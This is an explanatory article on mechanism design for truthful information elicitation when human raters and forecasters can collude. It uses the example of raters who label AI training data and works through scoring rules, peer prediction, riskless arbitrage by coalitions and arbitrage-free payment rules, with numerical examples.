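# Eliciting truthful expert and human feedback when reporters can collude: what mechanism design can guarantee

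## Truthful reporting and the ways reporters can collude

Information elicitation is the study of how to get truthful answers from people who know something that the person asking does not. It belongs to mechanism design, the part of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people would produce it. The designer is the person or body that asks the questions and sets the rules. A reporter is anyone who answers, called an expert when giving probabilities and a rater when judging items. Most work in the field considers one reporter at a time and checks whether that person could gain by lying. Reporters collude when they choose their answers jointly, and a group that does this is called a coalition. Even if a rule ensures that no reporter can gain by lying alone, a coalition may still gain by lying together.

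Firms that build language models, for example, pay people to read a prompt and two answers and say which answer is better, then train the model toward the kind of answer raters prefer. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker in India describes doing this job on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. AI firms buy these opinions because they have no answer key, so they cannot easily tell a considered judgement from a random click. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, treats this as a principal-agent problem with hidden information. The reporter can submit anything without direct penalty, while working out an honest opinion takes effort that a flat fee does not reward.

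### When telling the truth pays

A signal is what a reporter privately observes or concludes about an item, and a report is what the reporter submits. With two possible signals and two possible reports, a reporter has four simple strategies, which are to report the signal, report its opposite, always give the first answer, or always give the second. A payment rule is incentive compatible if reporting the signal is the reporter's best strategy, in either a stronger or a weaker sense of "best".

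The stronger one is achievable when the designer can later check the answer. Suppose the firm asks an expert for the probability that its new model will beat the old one in next month's test. Under the quadratic scoring rule, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, an expert who reports r receives 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the new model wins and 1 − r² dollars if it loses. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, calculate the payments for a report of 0.6 as 84 cents if the event happens and 64 cents if it does not. An expert who believes 0.6 therefore expects 0.6 × 84 + 0.4 × 64 = 76 cents. If the same expert exaggerated to 0.9, the payments would be 99 cents or 19 cents, and the expected payment would fall to 67 cents. In general, reporting r instead of a true belief p lowers the expected payment by (r − p)² dollars, so only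 the truthful report maximizes it.

A payment with this property is a strictly proper scoring rule. If the truth is never worse than another report but may tie with it, the rule is only weakly proper. A flat fee is weakly proper, and as Freeman and colleagues point out, it gives nobody a reason to gather information that takes effort or money to get. The same terms apply to contract functions, which are rules that set every expert's pay from all the reports and the outcome.

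Under a strictly proper scoring rule, reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other reporters do. Lehmann adds the condition that the expert cares only about expected pay. An expert who dislikes risk may move the reported probability toward one half, where the quadratic rule pays 75 cents whether or not the event happens.

No later test will show which of two chatbot answers is better, but the firm can compare raters' reports with each other. This approach, called peer prediction, makes each rater's pay depend on what the others submit. Truthful reporting can then be a rater's best choice if the others are truthful, averaging over the signals they may have seen. This makes truthful reporting a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which is the weaker meaning of incentive compatible.

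### Two raters and two answers

A small example shows the difference. Two raters see the same pair of answers, one on the left of the screen and one on the right. Each privately concludes that one of them is better, with these joint probabilities:

| | Rater 2 prefers left | Rater 2 prefers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater 1 prefers left | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Rater 1 prefers right | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each rater prefers the left answer half the time. A rater who prefers left can infer that the other does too with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the same holds for right. Suppose the firm pays each rater one dollar when the two reports match and nothing when they differ. If rater 2 is honest, rater 1 expects 80 cents from reporting truthfully and 20 cents from reporting the opposite, so honesty is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Honesty is not a dominant strategy, because if rater 2 always says "left", rater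 1 does best by always saying "left" too, and both then collect a dollar on every item.

The calculation needs a common prior, meaning that both raters hold the beliefs in the table before they read anything. A rater might instead think that colleagues choose the left answer with probability 0.7 even when the right one looks better. After concluding that the right answer is better, this rater expects 70 cents from saying "left" and 30 cents from truthfully saying "right".

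The table fits the basic setting of *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), which has two signals, the same distribution for every rater, and positive correlation between raters. The paper also assumes that the distribution changes when the two signals swap names, but in the table it stays the same. So if both raters always report the opposite of what they think, they still match 80 percent of the time, and the firm could not detect the reversal from the reports alone.

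*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) lists a property called "strongly truthful", which falls between the two meanings of incentive compatible in strength. A mechanism is strongly truthful if honesty is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium that pays every reporter at least as much as any other equilibrium, and strictly more than any in which reporters do something other than rename the signals. The one-dollar matching rule is not strongly truthful, because "always left" is also an equilibrium and pays each rater 20 cents more than honesty does.

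### What colluders are able to do

The easiest way to collude is to agree on a strategy before anyone sees the task. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) describes a crowdsourcing site that gives workers 30 seconds per item, which leaves no time to discuss it, but the workers can settle on an answer the day before. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) separates agreements in which everyone follows the same strategy from those in which members play different parts. A public blog post is enough to coordinate the first kind, and its readers can stay anonymous. Assigning different parts requires somebody to know who the members are, and many colluders will not want to reveal their identities.

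Colluders who can talk after reading the item can also share signals. In the running example, the two raters could compare notes and both report rater 1's opinion whenever they disagree. They would match each other every time, just as they do under "always left". Sharing signals works better than "always left" if the firm adds an honest third rater whose signals relate to theirs as in the table. "Always left" matches the third rater only half the time, while rater 1's real opinion, submitted twice, matches 80 percent of the time, as honest reports would. The firm would then have only one independent judgement while believing it had two. Han and colleagues leave signal sharing out of their definitions because a site can assign tasks at random or set short deadlines, which keeps workers from conferring once they have seen an item. They add that where members can share signals, truth-telling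 fails in their setting even against coalitions of a small fixed size, because the shared signals change what each member believes.

Side payments can bring in raters who would otherwise have no reason to collude. If the rule instead pays rater 1 a flat dollar and rater 2 a dollar for matching rater 1, rater 1 earns the same whatever either rater reports. But if both always say "left", rater 2's expected pay rises from 80 cents to a dollar, and rater 2 can give 10 cents of the gain to rater 1. Jurca and Faltings doubted that colluders would often manage this, because tiny transfers are a nuisance to arrange and a website's reward points may not be transferable. Freeman and colleagues suggest that a hidden intermediary could avoid the nuisance by collecting everyone's reports, submitting altered ones and keeping the profit.

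Intermediaries of a sort already operate in AI rating work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in verified accounts on Outlier and similar platforms, in which the owner of a European or North American account lets someone in a poorer country do the work and the two split the wage. One worker in Kenya said a Canadian owner paid him 50 percent. Another man there, who said he managed a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier replied that it verifies every contributor's identity and deactivates suspicious accounts. The investigation found people controlling several accounts and dividing the pay, which is most of what a rating cartel would need, but it did not find that these accounts coordinated their ratings.

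One person who controls many accounts (researchers call the accounts sybils) is especially hard to guard against, because that person already knows all the signals and needs no side payments to coordinate the reports. Jurca and Faltings therefore assume that such a person chooses all the reports after seeing all the signals and cares only about the combined revenue.

The most extreme case is a coalition of all the raters, with side payments between them. Jurca and Faltings call this case trivially impossible to prevent. When pay depends on reports alone, some set of reports earns the largest total payment, and that set is the same whatever the raters saw. The coalition submits it every time and compensates any member who loses money. A single honest report from outside the coalition weakens this argument, because that report varies with the item.

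### What colluders want

Reporters may collude to earn more money, which causes the designer to overpay. Freeman and colleagues note that reporters who coordinate on one number also hide how much they disagreed, so the designer may place too much confidence in the pooled forecast. Coordinated reports also make it harder to identify the good forecasters.

Other colluders want to do less work. Two raters who agree to always choose the longer answer do not have to read either one. This literature calls length, or any other easily seen cue that replaces judgement, a "cheap signal". Raters can also settle on the same shortcut without talking to each other, so the firm will have trouble telling whether they colluded or were each avoiding work independently.

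Some reporters care about the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the people who label training data may be ideologically motivated as well as inattentive or strategic. Jurca and Faltings give an older example, authors who posted fake Amazon reviews to promote their own books or disparage a competitor's. They propose a safety margin, so that honest reporting earns more than lying by at least an amount the designer chooses to outweigh whatever the liar could earn elsewhere. This works only as far as the designer can guess the outside stake and afford to exceed it. Lehmann regards reporters with a stake in the decision as a separate problem that needs different mechanisms. One response is to use group-strategyproof rules, under which no coalition can make all its members better off by misreporting.

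### Measuring resistance to a coalition

A general definition comes from Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of markets in which AI agents trade services. Let τ be the largest coalition the designer wants to guard against, and B the largest gain the designer will tolerate. A rule is (τ, B)-collusion-resistant if, for every coalition C of at most τ members and every joint strategy open to it,

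(expected total for C when C colludes and all others are honest) − (expected total for C when everyone is honest) ≤ B.

In the running example with the one-dollar matching rule, a lone rater cannot gain by lying, so the rule is (1, 0)-resistant. Two honest raters expect $1.60 between them and two colluders get $2.00, so the rule is also (2, 0.40)-resistant, and 0.40 is the smallest possible B. Sharing signals would not earn the colluders more, since $2.00 is the most the rule can pay a pair.

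The 40-cent gain from collusion counts only pay, and the total gain can be larger under the same payment rule. If reading the answers takes effort that each rater values at 10 cents, colluding saves the pair another 20 cents and the gain becomes 60 cents. Or suppose reading takes no effort, but an outsider has promised the pair $5.00 if both choose the left answer. Honest raters both choose it 40 percent of the time, so together they expect $2.00 from the outsider and $1.60 in pay, or $3.60. Colluders get $7.00, a gain of $3.40.

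The size limit τ also depends on whether the designer counts people or accounts. Sun and colleagues assign τ = 1 and B = 0 to auction rules that deter one participant with many identities, because only one economic actor is involved. If one person controlled 40 rating accounts, a platform that counted accounts would need τ = 40 for the same guarantee. A bound for one person with many accounts does not protect against two people who conspire.

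So "collusion-proof" has no definite meaning until the designer states who may collude, which strategies they may use and whether they can pay each other. Auction theorists use several incompatible definitions. In the strongest one that Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025) describe in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, the colluders behave like a single bidder who can move goods and money freely among its members. Their definition of "group strategyproofness" is also stricter than the one above. It requires that no coalition can make one member better off without making another worse off. The rule that pays rater 1 a flat dollar fails this stricter test, because always saying "left" helps rater 2 without hurting rater 1. It passes the weaker test, because no agreement without side payments can make both raters better off. Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024), in *Collusion-Resilience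 in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, report a wider gap between definitions for auctions of scarce space on a blockchain. A rule there can stop all participants together from profiting at the system's expense, but no rule that keeps individual users bidding truthfully can also stop small coalitions from profiting at the expense of outsiders.

Whether a rule resists collusion can also depend on whether colluders judge a plan before or after seeing their signals. Han and colleagues give an example with 100 workers who each see a "high" or a "low" signal, high with probability two thirds. A worker with a high signal expects any other worker to have one with probability 0.8, and a worker with a low signal expects another low with probability 0.6. The rule compares each worker with all the others using a rescaled quadratic score, under which a "high" report earns 0.92 against another "high"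 and −0.28 against a "low". Suppose 30 of the workers agree to report "high" whatever they see. A member with a high signal then expects to earn 0.75, up from 0.68 under honest reporting, while one with a low signal expects 0.41, down from 0.52. Averaged over both signals, the plan raises expected pay slightly, from 0.627 to 0.637. Workers who judge the plan by that average will join, but those who refuse any plan that could leave them worse off once they have seen their signal will not. Han and colleagues define resistance to collusion separately for each kind of worker.

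## How separately paid forecasters can profit together

The quadratic scoring rule keeps a lone expert honest, but in the 1980s Simon French noticed that a group of experts can earn more under it, without risk, by misreporting together. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) illustrates this with three experts who put the chance of rain at 40, 50 and 90 percent. The designer pays each expert separately by the quadratic rule.

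| | Pay if it rains | Pay if it stays dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert who reports 40% | $0.64 | $0.84 |
| Expert who reports 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Expert who reports 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 |
| Total for honest reports | $2.38 | $1.78 |
| Total if all three report 60% | $2.52 | $1.92 |

If all three experts report 60 percent, they collect 14 cents more in total than if they reported honestly, whether or not it rains. But if it rains, each receives 84 cents, which is 15 cents less than the third expert would have earned honestly. So the three agree in advance to pool their pay, give each member what an honest report would have earned, and split the remaining 14 cents equally. Each gains almost 5 cents in either case.

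Without the side payments, each expert would expect to lose the square of the difference between belief and report, which is 4 cents for the first expert, 1 cent for the second and 9 cents for the third. The group is still certain to gain because each expert calculates this loss using a different probability of rain, while the group's total depends only on the weather.

*Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) introduced the term "arbitrage" for this kind of riskless joint gain. Freeman and colleagues adapted the definition and made it slightly broader, so that a coalition has an arbitrage if some joint misreport never lowers its total pay and raises it under at least one outcome.

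### Why the average report pays more

The experts gain because the quadratic payment is a concave function of the report. If it rains, pay rises quickly as a report moves up from zero and then levels off near 100 percent. Moving the first report from 40 to 60 percent therefore gains 20 cents, and moving the second from 50 to 60 gains 9, while moving the third down from 90 to 60 loses only 15. If it stays dry, the third expert gains 45 cents and the other two lose a total of 31, so the group gains 14 cents whether or not it rains.

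Whenever experts disagree, they earn more together by all reporting their average belief, and French showed that this holds for every concave scoring rule. This is because the value of a strictly concave curve at the average of several different points is higher than the average of its values at those points.

Under the quadratic rule, the gain is the sum of the squared distances between the beliefs and their average, here 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.14 dollars. It therefore grows quickly with disagreement. Chun and Shachter compare two experts who believe 20 and 80 percent with two who believe 40 and 60. Both pairs would report 50 percent, but the first pair would gain nine times as much (18 cents rather than 2 at the rates used here). In an example from Freeman and colleagues, experts who believe 20, 40 and 60 percent gain 8 cents by all reporting 40, so one of the three colluders reports truthfully.

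### The colluders' best report under any rule

Some strictly proper rules are not concave, and under those rules reporting the average belief may not guarantee a coalition a gain. For a reported probability r, the spherical rule pays r / √(r² + (1 − r)²) dollars if the event happens and (1 − r) / √(r² + (1 − r)²) dollars if it does not. Two experts who believe 10 and 40 percent and report honestly earn a total of 67 cents if the event happens and $1.83 if it does not. If both report the average, 25 percent, they earn less when the event happens (63 cents) and more when it does not ($1.90). If both instead report 27.5 percent, they earn more in both cases, 71 cents or $1.87. Chun and Shachter proved that for a yes-or-no event, whenever the members of a coalition disagree, every strictly proper scoring rule has a shared report that earns them more in both cases than honest reporting.

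Let G(p) be the pay that an honest expert expects when they believe the probability of rain is p. Under the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), a U-shaped curve that equals one dollar at both ends and 75 cents in the middle. The payments for a report r lie on the straight line tangent to this curve at r. The line's height at p = 1 is the payment if it rains, and its height at p = 0 is the payment if it stays dry. In between, its height is the pay that someone with belief p would expect from reporting r. Under a strictly proper rule, anyone whose belief differs from r must expect more from an honest report than from reporting r, so the line lies below the curve everywhere except at r. The curve is therefore strictly convex for every strictly proper rule.

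The average of the three lines for reports of 40, 50 and 90 percent runs from 59⅓ cents on the left to 79⅓ cents on the right, which are the average payments to the honest experts. This averaged line lies below the curve because at least two of the three lines do at every point. Raising it by 4⅔ cents without tilting it makes it touch the curve at 60 percent. Its ends are then at 64 and 84 cents, the two payments for a report of 60 percent. If all three experts report 60 percent, the group therefore gains 4⅔ cents per expert, whatever the weather.

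Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, describe this picture for any number of outcomes, with planes in place of lines. They call the point of contact the quasi-arithmetic pool of the experts' beliefs. For c experts on equal pay and a yes-or-no event, it is the report q that satisfies

G′(q) = (G′(p₁) + … + G′(p_c)) / c.

The slope G′ is the difference between what a report pays if the event happens and what it pays if it does not. If the three experts report honestly, rain pays them 20 cents less than dry weather, the same amount, and 80 cents more, respectively, for an average of 20 cents more. A report of 60 percent gives the same 20-cent difference, since it pays 84 cents in rain and 64 in dry weather.

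Other rules turn the same three beliefs into different joint reports:

| Scoring rule | Pay for report r if it rains | Joint report for beliefs of 40, 50 and 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic | 1 − (1 − r)² | 60.0%, the ordinary average |
| Logarithmic | ln r, plus any constant | 64.5%, from the geometric mean of the odds |
| Spherical | r / √(r² + (1 − r)²) | 57.2% |

The pool is one of many profitable misreports. In the quadratic example, any common report between 54.6 and 63.7 percent guarantees the experts a gain. At 54.6 percent, they would gain about 33 cents in dry weather but almost nothing in rain. Reporting 60 percent guarantees them 14 cents, and no other plan guarantees as much, even one with three different reports. This is because, under a strictly proper rule, an onlooker who believes 60 percent expects the group to earn most when everyone reports 60, so any other plan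 must pay the group less in at least one kind of weather.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) extends the result to any number of outcomes and every strictly proper scoring rule whose payments vary continuously with the report. Switching between these rules therefore changes what colluders report but does not stop them from profiting.

### Paying forecasters relative to each other

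The designer could instead make forecasters pay for each other's rewards. Under Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive scoring rule, each forecaster receives their own score minus the average score of all participants. The payments always sum to zero, so a coalition of everyone gains nothing, but smaller coalitions can still profit. Chun and Shachter show that such a coalition gains what it would under the ordinary rule, multiplied by the share of participants outside it. If three honest forecasters also take part in the rain example, the three colluders gain 7 cents instead of 14, and the honest forecasters lose those 7 cents. With many similar forecasters and equal stakes, the most profitable coalition contains half of them.

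Chun and Shachter have a narrower result for Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, which some prediction markets use. Forecasters take turns, and each receives the score of their own report minus the score of the report just before it. The coalition can profit if an outsider reports before each member's turn and the outsiders do not react to the members' reports. Chun and Shachter call these conditions rather strong. If two members reported consecutively, the first member's score would cancel out of their combined pay, so changing that report would earn them nothing.

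Where a platform displays the crowd's forecasts, one person can exploit concavity without accomplices. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined sites such as Good Judgment Open that compare each forecaster's score with those of others on the same question. Someone who knows nothing about the question can copy the average forecast and do at least as well as the average forecaster, and better if the forecasters disagree at all. In the rain example, a newcomer who copies 60 percent would earn 84 cents if it rains, against an average of 79⅓ for the other three. Sempere and Lawsen add that copied forecasts make the crowd's average slower to respond to news. They also note that a forecaster can open puppet accounts and make bad predictions with them, so that the main account looks better by comparison.

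### Buying opinions and keeping the difference

An intermediary can organize the collusion for the experts. Chun and Shachter imagine a web portal that offers to enter people's forecasts into a prediction market and promises each person whatever the market would have paid for their forecast. Instead of entering the individual forecasts, the portal submits the pooled forecast under every name. With the three experts above, it would receive $2.52 or $1.92, pay out $2.38 or $1.78, and keep 14 cents either way. Its operator doesn't need to know anything about the weather, and its customers may never learn that they belonged to a coalition.

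The portal pays its customers by a strictly proper rule, so they also have an incentive to tell it the truth. Experts who split the gain among themselves have no such guarantee of honesty from one another. In *Strictly proper mechanisms with cooperating players*, Chun (2011) found that honesty inside the coalition is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium under the quadratic rule, but the result requires each member to expect the others' average belief to match their own. Suppose the third expert believes 90 percent and knows that the other two believe 40 and 50 percent. Claiming 100 percent would reduce this expert's expected pay by 1 cent, but it would increase the apparent disagreement and so raise the expert's third of the gain by about 2 cents.

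Buying opinions need not hurt the designer. Neyman and Roughgarden describe a forecaster with no expertise who has a contract for a single forecast, pays three experts a third of the score each, and submits their pooled forecast. The forecaster keeps 4⅔ cents, and the designer gets a reasonable combination of three opinions after asking for only one. Pooling becomes a problem when the designer has paid for three separate opinions. The problem could be worse if the intermediary wanted the highest expected profit and did not mind risk. Chun and Shachter note that such an intermediary would submit a personal forecast in place of everyone's, so the designer would get one person's forecast three times.

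### What the designer loses

A designer who knew that the three forecasts ranged from 40 to 90 percent might consult more experts before acting, but would see no reason to after receiving three reports of 60 percent. Freeman and colleagues point out that organisers often put forecasters into small groups to discuss a question before they answer, which can improve accuracy but also gives them a chance to collude. The designer could not tell from the reports alone whether a group's members had come to believe the same forecast or had only agreed to submit it.

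Collusion also takes away the designer's choice of how to combine the forecasts. Giving the third expert twice the weight of each of the others would produce an average of 67.5 percent from honest reports. After collusion, the experts all report 60 percent, so every set of weights gives 60. The method of combining forecasts can matter more than the weights. Neyman considers two weather models that give a disaster probabilities of 0.1 and 20 percent. The ordinary average is about 10 percent, while the logarithmic pool is about 1.6 percent. An official might order an evacuation at 10 percent but not at 1.6 percent.

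Track records also become less useful for comparing forecasters, since identical reports earn identical scores. The designer cannot recover the original beliefs either, because many sets of beliefs lead to the same joint report and colluders can choose among many profitable reports.

The designer pays the colluders' surplus under an ordinary scoring rule, but honest participants pay it under a competitive one, which gives them less reason to take part. Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, warns that the extra cost could be arbitrarily large. Under the logarithmic rule, the gain does grow without limit as beliefs approach 0 and 100 percent, but under the quadratic rule used here, the riskless gain cannot exceed 25 cents per expert.

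Chun and Shachter identify one case in which colluders still give the designer the information she wants. If she pays by the quadratic rule and wants only the average forecast, colluders who all report their average produce the same result as honest reports would. Neyman and Roughgarden generalise this by advising designers to decide how to combine the forecasts and then pay by the scoring rule that matches that method. A designer who prefers logarithmic pooling, for example, would pay by the logarithmic rule. But this protects only the combined forecast, and only if the colluders choose the report with the largest guaranteed gain. In the rain example, they could guarantee a profit by reporting anything between 54.6 and 63.7 percent. To keep the individual reports honest, the designer would need a payment rule that removes the riskless profit, and Chun and Shachter thought a strictly proper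 rule of this kind was unlikely to exist.

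## Payment rules that remove riskless joint profit

With only two experts, a simple strictly proper rule removes riskless joint profit. It pays each expert their own quadratic score minus the other's. Neither expert can affect the score subtracted from their own, so an honest report is still the only one that maximizes their expected pay. The two payments always add up to zero, so no joint plan can raise the total.

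This is Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive rule with two participants and doubled stakes. In larger groups, that rule still lets some experts profit at the others' expense. To remove arbitrage, a rule must work against coalitions of every size.

Fixed prize pools have the same weakness. A commenter on Neyman's blog post *My PhD thesis: Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) described work with IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in which forecasters were rewarded by percentile rank. Neyman replied that such pay would be arbitrage-free but probably not proper, because an expert's best report would depend on the others' likely reports. The whole group cannot enlarge a fixed pool, but some of its members can sometimes guarantee themselves a profit by colluding. Suppose the most accurate of four forecasters takes the whole prize. Two outsiders report 40 and 60 percent, and two friends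 both believe 50. If both friends report 50, they win nothing. If one reports 39 and the other 61, one of them wins whether or not the event happens.

### Keeping reports away from 0 and 1

Freeman and colleagues found the first partial answer for groups of any size. Let S be the sum of all n experts' reported probabilities of rain, and let x be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. An expert who reports p receives

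(S − n/2)^k + k(x − p)(S − n/2)^(k−1),

where k is an even whole number that the designer chooses. With the other reports fixed, the first term is a strictly convex curve in the expert's own report. The two possible payments are the ends of the line tangent to that curve, so the rule is strictly proper by the construction in the previous section.

For a coalition of c experts whose reports add up to A, the total is

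c(S − n/2)^k + k(cx − A)(S − n/2)^(k−1).

The experts' reports affect their total pay only through their sum, so replacing 40, 50 and 90 percent with three reports of 60 changes nothing. Freeman and colleagues prove that if every report lies strictly between ε and 1 − ε, and k > (n + 2)/(2ε), then a higher sum always earns the coalition more if it rains and less if it stays dry. The coalition therefore can't gain in one kind of weather without losing in the other.

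Without the limits on reports, the proof breaks down near certainty. Take k = 2 and five experts, of whom three report 0 and two believe 98 percent. If those two are honest, each receives 27 cents if the event happens and $1.35 if it does not. If both report 97 percent instead, they receive 28 cents or $1.40, which is a riskless gain. (The figures printed in the paper leave out the factor k, but the gain is there either way.)

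Limits on reports are common. The prediction market PredictIt, for example, does not accept trades below 1 cent or above 99 cents. An expert whose belief lies outside the limits does best by reporting the nearest permitted number.

The size of the payments is a much bigger obstacle. For five experts and ε = 0.1, k has to exceed 35, and Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could then reach about 10^13. That estimate assumes all five experts report 1, which the limits forbid, but the payments are also impractical for permitted reports. With k = 36, if all five report 90 percent and the event does not happen, each owes the designer about a trillion dollars. If all five report 60 percent, none of them gains or loses even a billionth of a dollar. The designer can divide every payment by a trillion, but then the experts near the middle have even less reason to care what they report.

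Oddly, the difference between two experts' payments under this rule also does not depend on the weather. When the reports average more than 50 percent, whoever gave the lower probability earns more, whether or not it rains. Freeman and colleagues point out that the rule therefore fails a modest test they call weak distinguishability. The test requires that someone who reported 100 percent earn more than someone who reported 0 if the event happens, and less if it does not.

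### Thresholds and medians

Freeman and colleagues also gave up strict properness to find rules that need no limits on reports. They first found that a designer can pay each expert separately without creating arbitrage exactly when the scoring rule offers at most two different pairs of payments. The simplest useful example pays a dollar to everyone who reported at least 50 percent if it rains, and a dollar to everyone who reported less if it stays dry. The three experts in the rain example receive $2 in total if it rains and $1 if it stays dry. Each colluder who switches sides raises the total by a dollar in one kind of weather and lowers it by a dollar in the other.

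Allowing a third report is enough to bring arbitrage back. Suppose the designer uses the quadratic rule but accepts only reports of 0, 50 and 100 percent. Whatever the weather, two experts earn $1 between them if one reports 0 and the other reports 100, and $1.50 if both report 50.

The threshold rule gives weak incentives. An expert who believes 90 percent earns the same from any report between 50 and 100, and so loses nothing by reporting 60. To rule out such safe lies, Freeman and colleagues propose paying everyone the quadratic score of the median report. An expert's report then matters only if it changes the median. But for every possible lie, there is some set of reports by the others that would make the lie the median and lower the liar's expected payment. Honesty is therefore never worse than a given lie and is sometimes better, a property Freeman and colleagues call weakly dominant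 properness.

Arbitrage is impossible under the median rule because everyone's pay depends on a single forecast, the median. If colluders move the median up, they earn more if it rains and less if it stays dry, and moving it down does the reverse. However, everyone receives the same pay, so an expert who thought rain impossible earns as much on a wet day as one who was certain of it. In a large group, a single report seldom changes the median, so an expert who has to do work to form an opinion may not bother.

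The two rules can be combined, but only in the right proportions. Suppose two experts are certain of rain, a third is certain it will stay dry, and the designer adds the full median score to the threshold payment. Honest reports earn the three of them $5 in total if it rains and $1 if it does not. If all three report 50 percent, they earn more in either case, $5.25 or $2.25. Freeman and colleagues prevent this by adding only 1/(n + 1) of the median score, here a quarter. Reporting 50 percent then lowers the group's total in dry weather from $1 to 56 cents. The combined rule distinguishes good reports from bad ones, leaves no safe lies and is arbitrage-free, and they consider such rules compelling practical options. They also extend them to events with several outcomes, by paying first for the forecast of one outcome and then, if it does not occur, for the forecast of the rest.

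### A strictly proper rule for all reports

A year later, Neyman and Roughgarden found a family of rules that are strictly proper and arbitrage-free with no limits on reports. For each expert, let a be the probability that the expert gave to the outcome that actually happened. A 40 percent forecast of rain has a = 0.4 if it rains and a = 0.6 if it stays dry. Let t be the average of a among the other n − 1 experts, and let Q(r) = 1 − (1 − r)² be the quadratic score in dollars. The expert receives

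Q(a) − (n − 1)² Q(t) + b·t.

The constant b must be negative or at least 2(n − 1)², which is 8 for three experts. The paper doubles every amount, so its constant α is 2b.

Apart from a fixed fee, the rule of Freeman and colleagues with k = 2 is the same formula with b = n(n − 1). For three experts, b is 6, which falls in the forbidden gap. Freeman and colleagues made their rule safer by raising the exponent, which made the payments grow very large, while Neyman and Roughgarden kept the squares and changed the constant.

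The proof for two outcomes is shortest with b = 2(n − 1)², the smallest positive value allowed. The second and third terms of the formula then combine into (n − 1)²t². This is the square of the total probability that the other experts gave to what happened. So each expert receives

Q(a) + (sum of the others' a)².

The second part does not depend on the expert's own report, so the rule is strictly proper.

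For the coalition's total, let T be the sum of a over all the experts. One expert's pay is

2a − a² + (T − a)² = T² + 2a(1 − T).

The a² terms cancel, and this is the step that matters. It removes the curvature that rewarded colluders for averaging their reports. Now add up the payments to a coalition of c experts, writing A for the sum of a inside the coalition and B for the sum outside it, so that T = A + B. The total is

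(c − 2)A² + 2(c − 1)AB + 2A + cB².

The coalition controls only A, so its total depends only on its average report. With two or more members, none of the coefficients is negative and the term 2A increases with A, so the coalition earns more when it gave more probability to the outcome that happened.

If the coalition changes its reports but the sum of its probabilities for rain stays the same, its pay stays the same in both kinds of weather. If that sum rises, the sum for dry weather falls by the same amount, and the coalition earns less if it stays dry. If the sum for rain falls, the coalition earns less if it rains. Any change in the sum therefore lowers the coalition's pay under one of the outcomes, so there is no arbitrage.

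For negative b, the coalition's total falls as A rises, and the rest of the argument is the same. With w possible outcomes, b must be either negative or no smaller than w(n − 1)². The proof in Neyman's thesis takes the outcome whose combined probability the coalition changed the most in one direction, and shows that the coalition loses money if that outcome occurs.

In the rain example, with b = 8, the payments are as follows:

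| | Pay if it rains | Pay if it stays dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert who reports 40% | $2.60 | $1.20 |
| Expert who reports 50% | $2.44 | $1.24 |
| Expert who reports 90% | $1.80 | $1.40 |
| Total for honest reports | $6.84 | $3.84 |
| Total if all three report 60% | $6.84 | $3.84 |
| Total if all three report 70% | $8.61 | $2.61 |

The experts can no longer make the 14 cents they could under the plain quadratic rule. They can still agree to report 60 percent, but they gain nothing by it, and they would be worse off if arranging it took any effort.

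The expert who was most confident of rain earns the least when it rains. Reporting 60 percent instead of 90 would still lower that expert's expected pay by 9 cents, so the expert has no incentive to lie. But most of an expert's pay here comes from the accuracy of the others, so a designer who wants to find the best forecasters should judge them by their scores rather than their pay. With a negative b, more accurate experts always earn more than less accurate ones, but the group as a whole earns less the more probability it gave to what happened.

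Payments also grow with the size of the group. If everyone reports 100 percent and the event happens, the version in the table pays each expert 1 + (n − 1)² dollars, which is $5 with three experts, $82 with ten and $9,802 with a hundred. Yet an expert's own report never changes their pay by more than a dollar. This is far better than a trillion-dollar debt, but a designer with a fixed budget would still have to shrink the reward for honesty as the group grew. Freeman and colleagues had asked whether an arbitrage-free rule can keep the total payout the same whatever the experts report. The new rule does not settle that, because its total varies with the reports.

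The guarantee needs no common prior and holds even if the colluders know everyone's forecast in advance, but it assumes that their beliefs stay fixed. In the blog post about the thesis, Neyman suggests treating these as the beliefs experts hold after talking to each other at length, since in practice such discussions often end in disagreement. If a conversation moves all three experts to 60 percent, three reports of 60 percent are honest, and no payment rule will recover their earlier opinions.

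### Gains that colluders only expect

Suppose three experts all believe that the chance of rain is 50 percent. Under the rule in the table, if they all report honestly, each earns $1.75 whether or not it rains. If they all report 100 percent instead, each earns $5 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Each then expects to earn $2.50, which is 75 cents more than from honest reports.

The plan is not arbitrage, because the experts lose money on a dry day. But people who care about expected pay, as the theory of scoring rules assumes, would agree to it. Neyman therefore defines a broader property: a rule admits expected arbitrage if some coalition has a joint misreport that at least one member expects to raise the coalition's total pay and none expects to lower it. With three or more experts, every rule in the family admits expected arbitrage. The plan above has an expected gain of ((n −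 1)² − 1)/4 dollars per expert for any b, or $20 each in a group of ten.

Ordinary arbitrage under a scoring rule requires experts to disagree, but here they agree completely, so one person who controlled all three accounts could do the same thing alone. That person's expected total payment is a convex function of the common report, so the best report is either 0 or 100 percent, whatever the person believes.

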